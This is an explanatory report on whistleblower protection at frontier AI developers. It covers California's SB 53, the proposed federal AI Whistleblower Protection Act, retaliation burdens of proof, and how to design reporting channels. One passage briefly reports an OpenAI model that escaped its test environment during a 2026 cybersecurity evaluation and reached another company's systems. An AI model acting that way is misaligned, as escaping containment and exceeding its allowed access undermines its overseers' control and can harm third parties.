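# Whistleblower protection at frontier AI developers: bans on retaliation and duties to set up reporting channels

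## What the two duties are and why they have been applied to AI developers

Whistleblower protection laws shield people who report wrongdoing or danger in the organisation they work for. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models, and since 2025 legislators in California and elsewhere have written whistleblower rules specifically for them. The rules take two forms. A *retaliation ban* forbids an employer from punishing a person for making a protected report. A *channel duty* requires the company to set up and run an internal procedure for receiving and answering reports.

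A legislature can enact either one alone. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California's governor signed in September 2025, contains both.

### How the duties differ

Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model without running a safety test it had promised to run. She tells the state's Attorney General, and the company dismisses her. A retaliation ban helps her only at this point, and she usually has to bring a claim and show that her report contributed to the dismissal, which can be hard. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

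A channel duty requires the company to have a working reporting procedure before any employee notices a problem. A company without one breaks the law even if nobody has anything to report. Such a breach may have no victim, and therefore no obvious plaintiff.

| | Retaliation ban | Channel duty |
|---|---|---|
| What the company owes | To refrain from punishing a protected report | To build and run a procedure that receives and answers reports |
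| When the duty applies | After a report and a punishment | Before anyone reports |
| Typical breach | A dismissal, a demotion, a withheld benefit | No procedure, or reports that go unanswered |
| Who suffers from the breach | An identifiable person | Possibly nobody |

The distinction between the two duties is a little less clear in practice, because statutes that ban retaliation often also forbid companies from silencing employees. California's general whistleblower statute, for example, also forbids company policies that stop employees from reporting, and a company can break that rule without punishing anyone.

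Each duty is weak without the other. If the law only bans retaliation, an employee must work out for herself whom to report to and hope that the statute covers that recipient. She may also reveal her name to the managers she is complaining about, without protection from retaliation, if the law requires only a reporting channel.

### The default that the duties change

Most employees in the United States work "at will," meaning their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law rules out the particular reason. Whistleblower statutes are exceptions to this rule, but the rule still applies to an employee whose report falls outside a statute's wording, however serious the danger she reported.

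California's general exception, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, applies in every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects employees who report to a government agency, or to someone with authority over them at work, what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. New York's general statute is broader on both points, so the default protection varies by state.

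The gap matters for AI because many of the feared dangers come from lawful conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may plainly be risky and break the company's rules without violating any statute. Section 1102.5 would have given little protection to an employee who reported it to the state.

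A legislature can close this gap by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken, or by making the broken promise illegal. SB 53 does some of each. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who reports a departure from the framework is reporting a legal violation, and the older section 1102.5 protects her. The Institute for Law & AI considers the increase in reportable safety issues the law's main success in this area.

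### Why legislators rely on insiders

The case for protecting AI employees in particular is that people outside the companies can see little of what happens inside them. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. On average, they scored 47% for information about the risks of their models and 31% for information about what they do to reduce those risks. Outsiders know even less about security. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cites these scores, they cannot tell whether the leading companies follow several practices for protecting model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned), including access controls and the detection of insider threats. Even when a company brings in outside testers, the public may not know how long the testers had with the model or what they were free to disclose.

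The scores are two years old, and SB 53 has since forced companies to publish more. But insiders are still needed even when a company publishes a safety framework. If a company announces that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, the people who were supposed to run the test are best placed to know if the company skipped it.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April 2025 hearing of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, added that most government bodies lack the specialised knowledge to evaluate these models without information from inside the companies, and that no comprehensive regulation obliged the companies to supply it. The bill's sponsors argued that researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know of a serious danger. Whistleblower rules also carry little political risk for legislators, since they do not tell a company what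 it may build. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommended them as a light-touch measure that gives the government access to information about risks.

The staff's argument also points to a problem with whistleblowing, because an official who cannot evaluate a model will also struggle to evaluate a report about one. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The finding deserves some caution because Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. Still, it is consistent with the committee staff's concession about government expertise.

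Ganz and Koch object more fundamentally that SB 53 puts the burden on the wrong people. Developers must publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but they generally need not report a specific new danger until it has caused harm. Before then, an employee has to give the warning, and may lose their career for it. Ganz and Koch would rather have California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, require much more detail in them. This is a good argument against relying on whistleblowers alone, but it gives no reason to leave them unprotected, and Ganz and Koch do not claim that it does.

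The company also has interests to protect. A disclosure can expose trade secrets, and a careless one can reveal the information that makes a model dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues give this as a reason for the law to be clear about where a report may go.

### How the demand arose

The campaign for these rules began with a dispute over contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although nearly $2 million of his vested equity was at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

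On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that AI companies hold a lot of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could provide that information, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements silenced them, and ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

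They addressed four requests to the companies themselves, as voluntary commitments:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits. This comes close to a retaliation ban, though one that deals with contracts and equity where most statutes have dismissal in mind.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. This is a channel duty, and a wide one, because the channel leads out of the company as well as up to its board.
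3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may take concerns about the technology to the public as well as to those same recipients, so long as they protect trade secrets. This resembles neither duty closely. It is a general permission to speak, and an employee could rely on it only if a ban on retaliation stood behind it.
4. Do not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This is a retaliation ban with a channel built into its conditions.

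The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but held that until then employees should remain free to go to the public. A company that wanted to keep its troubles private would therefore have had a reason to create such a process.

Legislators adopted the ban on retaliation and the duty to set up a reporting channel, but not the wide range of recipients. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent. The law protects reports of catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to an independent expert organisation, which the letter's signatories had wanted as a recipient.

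At the start of October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, suspected they were whistleblowers. OpenAI did not disclose what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerned a danger of the kind SB 53 covers. Even if it did, the statute probably does not protect disclosure to a private organisation.

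The demand reached California's legislature through SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom also convened a working group led by three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. In the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but they named whistleblower protection as a key instrument of transparency, alongside third-party evaluation and the public sharing of information.

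The paper's discussion of whistleblowers is short and consists mainly of design choices. It starts from the ban on retaliation, defining protection as a set of safeguards against it, and then covers reporting channels when it considers where reports should go and how to keep them secure and perhaps anonymous. It notes that protecting contractors as well would strengthen accountability but might oblige developers to build additional channels. It also suggests that legislators consider covering more than violations of law, borrowing from cybersecurity the idea of "good faith" reporting of risks. The paper deliberately sets aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, though it calls both essential. This is a large omission for anyone using it as a guide to drafting, because a protection does little if nobody enforces it or if a contract can frighten people out of using it.

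SB 53's whistleblower rules predate the working group's final report, so the bill was not simply that report put into statute. The committee analysis of April 2025 shows that the bill already contained a retaliation ban and an anonymous reporting process, along with a plan for a public computing cluster and little else. The state Senate passed it on 28 May, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) records, about three weeks before the final report appeared. The working group had circulated a draft in March, which may have influenced the bill. Legislators later added the transparency duties that employees can now help to enforce.

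### Which companies the rules reach

In the March 2025 version of SB 53, a developer was anyone who had trained a foundation model with computing power costing at least $100 million. The final law counts computing operations instead. It defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started to train one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds.

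SB 53 bans every frontier developer from retaliating against whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, but it requires only the large ones to set up reporting channels.

The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can cross the threshold by further training a model it already has. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so an AI laboratory with modest sales can be "large" if its corporate group has enough revenue.

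Naming the companies is harder than it should be, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. Outsiders have to estimate it. The research organisation behind Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, for instance, reviewed the releases of companies known to own enough hardware, then searched benchmark results for lesser-known developers whose models scored as well as very large ones. The published counts differ accordingly:

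- In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon.
- As of 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only one large frontier developer, OpenAI.
- Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no existing model comes near the computing threshold, which is hard to square with its own count and contradicts the other two.

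New York opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* both name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. These names appear to come from the journalists, because according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), neither the law nor the state's announcement identifies any company.

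For late 2026, OpenAI is a large frontier developer on every specific account, and Anthropic very probably is too. Google, Meta and Microsoft earn far more than $500 million a year, so their status depends only on their computing power, which cannot be firmly established from the public record. xAI was already a frontier developer in January, but whether it is a large one depends on its revenue and that of its affiliates, which is reassessed each calendar year. The definitions may also change, because California's Department of Technology must review them annually and recommend changes. New York's registration deadline is 1 January 2027, and from then on at least one state should have a list based on the companies' own figures.

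## How a ban on retaliation works

A worker who brings a retaliation claim has to prove four things in order: that the law covers her and her report, that her employer knew about the report, that the employer then punished her, and that the report was one of the reasons. If she fails to prove any of these, she loses, however strong the rest of her evidence. If she proves all four, the employer can still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same without the report. If it cannot prove that, the court or agency decides what remedy she gets.

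The details vary between statutes, and California's are the most useful to follow because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there. SB 53 also applies the same burden of proof to reports of catastrophic risk as the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5.

### What the worker has to show

The worker must first belong to the group that the statute protects. Her contract and payslips usually show whether she is an employee. SB 53 also requires that her job involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so her job description and the work she actually did are evidence too. An engineer who runs the company's billing system and hears about a skipped safety test would probably fail this step under SB 53. If skipping the test broke a law, she could still rely on section 1102.5, which protects employees whatever their job.

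The next element of a claim is the report, which must concern a subject the statute covers, go to a recipient it lists, and rest on reasonable grounds. The best evidence is the report itself, written and dated. A claim can fail at this step because the worker complained without making clear what was wrong. A researcher who tells her manager that an evaluation is not good enough may only be disagreeing about methods. If she instead writes that the company published a promise to run a test and then released the model without running it, she is reporting a violation of SB 53, at least if the company is one of the largest developers.

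An employee's report can be protected even if she is wrong, so long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew the facts. This matters in a laboratory where an employee reports a skipped test to the same managers who skipped it.

Safety researchers face a further difficulty because finding and reporting dangers is their job. An employer can argue that a researcher who writes up a failed evaluation is only doing what she is paid to do. Section 1102.5 rules this argument out because it protects a disclosure even when making it is part of the employee's duties. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa criticises decisions that made federal employees whose job includes such reporting meet a harder test than other government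 whistleblowers. He has introduced a bill to reverse those decisions.

The employer must also have known about the report. This is easy to show if the worker wrote to the manager who later dismissed her, but much harder if she reported anonymously, because the company can answer that nobody knew who had complained. A report to the Attorney General raises the same problem. Useful evidence includes forwarded e-mails, access logs, and messages in which a manager guesses at the source. Most of it is on the company's servers, so she may not see it until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

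Dismissal, demotion and suspension clearly count as punishment. For smaller changes, California courts ask whether the employer materially affected the terms or conditions of the job, and a cold manager or a critical remark is usually not enough. Some cases specific to AI laboratories are less clear, such as when a company leaves a researcher's salary unchanged but cuts off her access to its newest model or to the computing power she needs for experiments. She would need evidence that this damaged her work and prospects.

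Finally, she has to connect the report to the punishment. Timing is often the first evidence she has, and a dismissal three weeks after a report is stronger evidence than one a year later. She can also show that the company departed from its usual procedure, changed its explanation, or treated colleagues with similar records better. The connection is much harder to show if she had a long record of poor performance before the report.

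### Who has to prove what

By this point the two sides often agree on what happened and disagree only about why. The company holds most of the evidence about why, since its managers made the decision and wrote the e-mails about it. The outcome can therefore depend on which side must prove the reason and how strong the proof must be.

The US Supreme Court set out one test in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 race discrimination case. The worker first presents enough evidence to make an unlawful motive plausible. The employer must then give a lawful reason for what it did, but does not have to prove it. The worker must then prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one. This is hard if the employer had both a genuine lawful reason and an unlawful one, because the genuine reason is not a pretext.

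California's legislature wrote a different test for whistleblowers in 2003, in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code. It has two stages:

1. The worker proves by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. *Preponderance* means more likely than not. A *contributing factor* is one of the reasons, and need not be the main one.
2. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had made no report. *Clear and convincing* means highly probable, which is a heavier burden than the worker's.

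Some courts kept using the older test anyway, until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in a chain of hardware stores. He claimed that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not ordered, so PPG would not have to buy it back from the stores. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance.

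A federal trial judge applied *McDonnell Douglas* and rejected Lawson's whistleblower claim before trial because he could not show that PPG's reason was a pretext. The federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court which test was correct, and it answered that section 1102.6 governs these claims and that workers do not have to satisfy *McDonnell Douglas*. Lawson had to prove that his complaints contributed to the decision, but not that his performance was good or that PPG had lied about it.

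The US Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor recommended removing him, and UBS dismissed him in early 2012, citing staff cuts. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, and a jury awarded him about $900,000.

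An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the worker has to show that the report contributed to the employer's action, but not that the employer was hostile towards her. An employer would break the law even if it removed a whistleblower because it sincerely believed she would be happier in a job that did not involve certifying anything.

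Suppose a manager at an AI company moves a researcher off a project because her objections are slowing the launch, and sincerely believes this is good management. Under the reasoning in *Murray*, the manager's good intentions are no defence if the objections were a protected report and the move was serious enough to count as punishment.

The contributing-factor test still has limits. In February 2025, after Murray's case returned to the appeals court, the court threw out the verdict again because of how the trial judge had defined a contributing factor. The judge had told jurors that it included anything that tended to affect the decision in any way, but the appeals court held that the report must actually have contributed. Murray then faced a new trial, thirteen years after his dismissal.

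A favourable burden of proof also helps only the workers the law covers. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley claims in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Workers won 3.6% of the cases at the Labor Department's first stage and 6.5% of the appeals that followed. Moberly attributed much of this to officials who read the law's coverage narrowly. His figures are old, and Congress has since widened the statute, but they are a reason to check a law's definitions closely before relying on its burden of proof.

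### A dismissal in a reorganisation

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests whether AI models can help with biological weapons. Her employer, a large frontier developer, has promised in its published safety framework to run such a test before every release. On 2 March she e-mails the head of research to point out that the company has released a model without the test. On 30 March the company announces a reorganisation and dismisses 12 of the 80 people in her division, including her.

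She can easily prove the early steps. She is an employee with a safety job. The framework and her e-mail show what she reported and why she had reasonable cause to believe it, and she sent the e-mail to someone with authority to look into the matter. Dismissal is clearly a punishment. It may be harder to prove that the person who chose whom to dismiss knew about her report, because that person might not have been the head of research. If it was a different executive, she needs evidence that the executive had heard about her e-mail or acted on the advice of someone who had.

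To show causation, she starts with the four-week gap. Since 2024, section 98.6 of the California Labor Code has contained a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of protected conduct, including reports that section 1102.5 protects. Her best evidence would be the successive drafts of the dismissal list. If a draft from 20 February omits her name and one from 9 March includes it, the company will have to explain what changed.

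The company then has to prove that it would have dismissed her even if she had never sent the e-mail. Proving that the reorganisation was genuine is not enough, since a company may urgently need to save money and still pick a particular person because she complained.

Suppose the jurors are convinced that her report was one of the reasons she lost her job, but also think it 60% likely that she would have lost it anyway. If the law required her to prove that she would have kept her job had she not reported, she would lose, because the jurors think that only 40% likely. Under section 1102.6 she wins, because 60% is less than the "highly probable" that "clear and convincing" evidence requires. Courts do not put an exact figure on "clear and convincing," but the test matters most in cases in this middle range.

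| What the company's records show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A plan from January closes her whole team, and nobody changed it after her report | The company has a strong defence |
| A manager who had read her e-mail chose two people from a team of five, and she had the best reviews | She probably wins |
| An executive who knew nothing of the report applied a fixed rule, such as last in, first out | She fails on knowledge and causation |
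| The manager had documented her missed deadlines since January, but also called her "a problem" after the e-mail | The report probably contributed, and the result depends on how convincing the January record is |

If the whistleblower wins, the remedy is meant to put her where she would have been without the dismissal. For this, she needs payslips, the terms of her equity, and proof that she looked for other work. Her old job may be the hardest to recover, because the company may have closed her team, and her former managers may not want to share sensitive work with someone who has sued them.

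### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Grassley's U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would extend this kind of claim to AI workers across the country. Its only operative section would ban retaliation by forbidding an employer to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against a person because of a protected report. The ban would also cover former employees and independent contractors.

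The bill protects workers who report misconduct to a supervisor, or to someone else at the company who they reasonably believe can investigate or stop it. It does not require the company to set up a reporting procedure, tell employees about one, or answer the reports it receives. A company could therefore ignore every warning and still comply with the bill, as long as it did not punish anyone for giving one.

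Two definitions determine what she may report. An *AI security vulnerability* is any security failure or lapse that could allow a person, including a foreign entity, to acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. *Emerging* means roughly state of the art at the time, so poor security around an old model would not count.

An *AI violation* is either of the following:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
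- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that the development, deployment or use of AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The second item makes the bill stronger than most state laws because it covers dangers that break no law. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the statute that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before someone may speak. This standard is also much lower than SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

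The bill uses the term "AI violation" only to define what a worker may report without punishment. A company's failure to respond to a danger can count as one, but it would not be illegal under the bill, which sets no penalty for it.

The definitions also leave gaps, one of which affects a worker who is the first to notice a danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting anyone who discloses a substantial and specific danger, but its wording covers a *failure to respond* to one. The office of Senator Chris Coons, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, describes it in the same narrower way in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). If a researcher tells her manager about a danger the day after finding it, the company has not yet failed to respond. A sympathetic court might still protect her, since the bill would otherwise reward her for keeping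 quiet until the company had failed. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger itself to the definition.

The security definition covers people stealing AI technology, not AI systems breaking out. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had warned beforehand that the test environment was weak, the security definition would cover her warning only if the same weakness would also have let someone steal the model. Otherwise, she would have to rely on the "danger" part of the definition and show that she reasonably believed the company had failed to respond.

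A third gap concerns companies' own rules. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, argues that the bill should also cover reports that a company has ignored its internal safety protocols. She cites OpenAI employees' complaints to the press about rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. SB 53 partly solves this problem for large developers in California, but among violations of law, the federal bill covers only those of federal law. To be protected under the bill, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would also need to show a substantial and specific danger. Otherwise, she would have to bring her claim under California law.

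The bill applies much more widely than the state laws because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue and covers the use of AI as well as its development. For example, it could protect a nurse who reported that her hospital was ignoring dangerous errors in an AI diagnostic system. But it excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

### Complaints, deadlines and remedies under the bill

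Under the U.S. Senate bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would start by filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill adopts the procedure and burden of proof in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, part of an aviation whistleblower law that Congress passed in 2000. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same section. The worker would therefore have to show that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the employer's action, and the employer would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. The bill also uses the words "discriminate" and "because of", as does the provision in *Murray*, so courts would have good reason to apply that decision to AI workers.

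Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department investigates and can order the employer to take the worker back while the dispute continues. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, she may sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Murray got his jury trial in the same way.

The bill's deadlines are easy to misread, and a worker who believes she has six years to act could lose her claim after 90 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as offering a six-year timeframe, but that applies only to the lawsuit. She must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint. It borrows the aviation procedure, which allows 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedure but extends the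 deadline to 180 days, which this bill does not do.

Even the time limit for the lawsuit is unclear. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the important facts, and in any case may not sue after ten years. Taken literally, this means the earlier of the first two deadlines applies, so a dismissed worker who understood the reason at once would have three years. But the ten-year limit would then be pointless, because the six-year limit would always expire first. The drafters may have meant the later deadline to apply.

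A worker who wins would be entitled to reinstatement with the seniority she would have had without the retaliation, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs and attorneys' fees. The Labor Department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. The bill provides no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reports of securities fraud.

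Double back pay may be worth less to an AI researcher than it sounds. If she earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work, she would receive $900,000 instead of $450,000. But the calculation normally subtracts what she earned elsewhere, and a researcher in demand may find a new job within weeks. Her larger loss could be equity, as it nearly was for Daniel Kokotajlo when he left OpenAI. The bill does not define back pay or mention equity, so she might have to recover the equity's value as ordinary compensatory damages, which the bill does not double.

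No agreement, company policy or condition of employment could waive the bill's rights and remedies. The bill also bars clauses that would force a worker into arbitration or mediation before she could seek relief. This is valuable because arbitration is usually private, so other employees cannot learn how the company behaved.

### The bill's progress

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with Coons, the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and the Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracking page last updated in June 2026, lists no later action on the bill. Supporters of the House version include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

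According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the labor committee in favour of the bill. The signatories included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI.

Neither that release nor Legal 500's account names anyone who opposes the bill. Most of the published criticism comes from people, such as Luskin, who want the bill to go further. Sayidali and colleagues also want changes, though they call it the strongest of the current proposals. The bill may have stalled only because legislators had little time and other priorities, but opponents can also stop a bill in committee without explaining why in public.

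In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 describes the bill as still pending on 5 November, which suggests that the attempt failed, but does not report whether a senator objected. At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

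Even if the bill had succeeded in the Senate, it would not have become law before the midterm elections. According to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026), the House had already left Washington in mid-September, and neither chamber expected to sit in October.

The annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, may be a more promising route. Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it in June 2026. A broad bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains its own whistleblower rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the start of December, although the disputes it describes concern chip exports.

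If the protections do not pass, either in this bill or as part of another law, before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee, and a Democrat will decide whether the labor committee takes the bill up.

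## How a duty to set up a reporting channel works

The federal bill would still let a company ignore its employees' warnings. A duty to set up a reporting channel addresses this problem, but it does little unless the law describes the procedure in some detail, because a web form that sends reports to an unread mailbox also counts as a reporting procedure.

A complete channel has seven steps:

1. Intake: someone at the company, or a contractor, receives the report.
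2. Acknowledgement: the reporter gets confirmation that it arrived.
3. Triage: someone decides how serious and urgent it is.
4. Investigation: a person independent of the accused finds out what happened.
5. Feedback: the company tells the reporter what it is doing about the problem.
6. Escalation: the board of directors hears about the report.
7. Records: the company keeps evidence of the report and its response.

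A legislature can set rules for each step of the reporting process, or it can require a "reasonable" process and leave most of the steps to the company, as California did in SB 53.

### Two existing models

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies listed on US stock exchanges. It requires the audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the company's accounts, to set up two procedures. One is for the "receipt, retention, and treatment" of complaints about accounting and auditing, and the other lets employees submit such concerns confidentially and anonymously (Journal of Accountancy, 2010). Section 806 of the same Act contains the retaliation ban under which Trevor Murray sued UBS.

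The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the detailed rule in 2003 and chose not to prescribe specific procedures. In the public consultation, those who wanted a detailed mandate were mainly consultants and firms that sold such services, along with several representatives of investors. A larger group preferred flexibility, and the SEC agreed because a very small company needs quite different procedures from a multinational with thousands of employees.

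The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, requires every private legal entity with 50 or more workers to set up a reporting channel. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Firms with up to 249 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports. Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive, so a company's exact duties depend on the national law, which may be stricter.

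| Step | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Confidential and anonymous submission by employees | A secure channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential; member states decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports |
| Acknowledgement | No rule | Within seven days |
| Triage | No rule | No rule for companies |
| Investigation | "Treatment" of complaints, under procedures the audit committee sets | "Diligent follow-up" by an impartial person or department |
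| Feedback | No rule | Within three months of the acknowledgement |
| Escalation | The audit committee, part of the board, sets up the procedures | No rule |
| Records | "Retention", for no stated period | A record of every report, which the company keeps no longer than necessary |

Congress wrote section 301 to address accounting scandals, and it does little for AI safety. Alphabet and Microsoft are listed companies, so an engineer at either could use this channel to report that managers had inflated revenue, but not that they had skipped a test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. The directive covers more because the EU can add new fields of law to it, as it has now done for AI.

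### Receiving and sorting reports

A statute can specify who may use the channel, whether they may stay anonymous, and who may read their reports. Under the directive, only authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity without her explicit consent, unless an official investigation or court case requires disclosure. The rule also covers any other information from which someone could deduce her identity. This matters at an AI laboratory, where a report about an evaluation may identify its author if only three people worked on it.

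An anonymous reporter withholds her name from everyone, while a confidential one trusts the handler to keep it secret. The directive lets member states decide whether companies must deal with anonymous reports, but it still protects an anonymous reporter from retaliation if someone later identifies her. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that it does not explicitly forbid companies from searching for the reporter. A search would probably succeed if few people had access to the channel.

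Acknowledging a report is the easiest step, and it sets the deadline for feedback. Suppose a researcher reports a skipped test on 2 March, and the company acknowledges her report on 5 March. Under the directive, she must receive feedback within three months, by 5 June. If the company never acknowledges the report, the three months run from the end of the seven-day acknowledgement period on 9 March, so feedback is due by 9 June and further silence does not delay it. If the law requires only a reasonable process, the researcher has no such dates, so she cannot tell a slow investigation from a lost message and does not know when to give up and go to a regulator.

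Both models cover triage in the least detail, although it may be the hardest step for an AI developer. A compliance officer who usually handles expenses fraud may not be able to tell a dispute over evaluation methods from evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The directive requires training for officials who handle reports at public authorities, but not for company staff who do the same job. It also lets member states allow those authorities to close clearly minor reports, provided they explain why, and to deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive at once.

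A legislature could adapt these rules for companies by requiring a technically qualified person to read every safety report and setting a deadline of a day or two for deciding whether the danger is imminent. Without such requirements, a company could put all its reports in one queue and argue that this was reasonable. A warning about an upcoming release might then wait behind an overtime dispute until the model was already public.

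### Investigating the report

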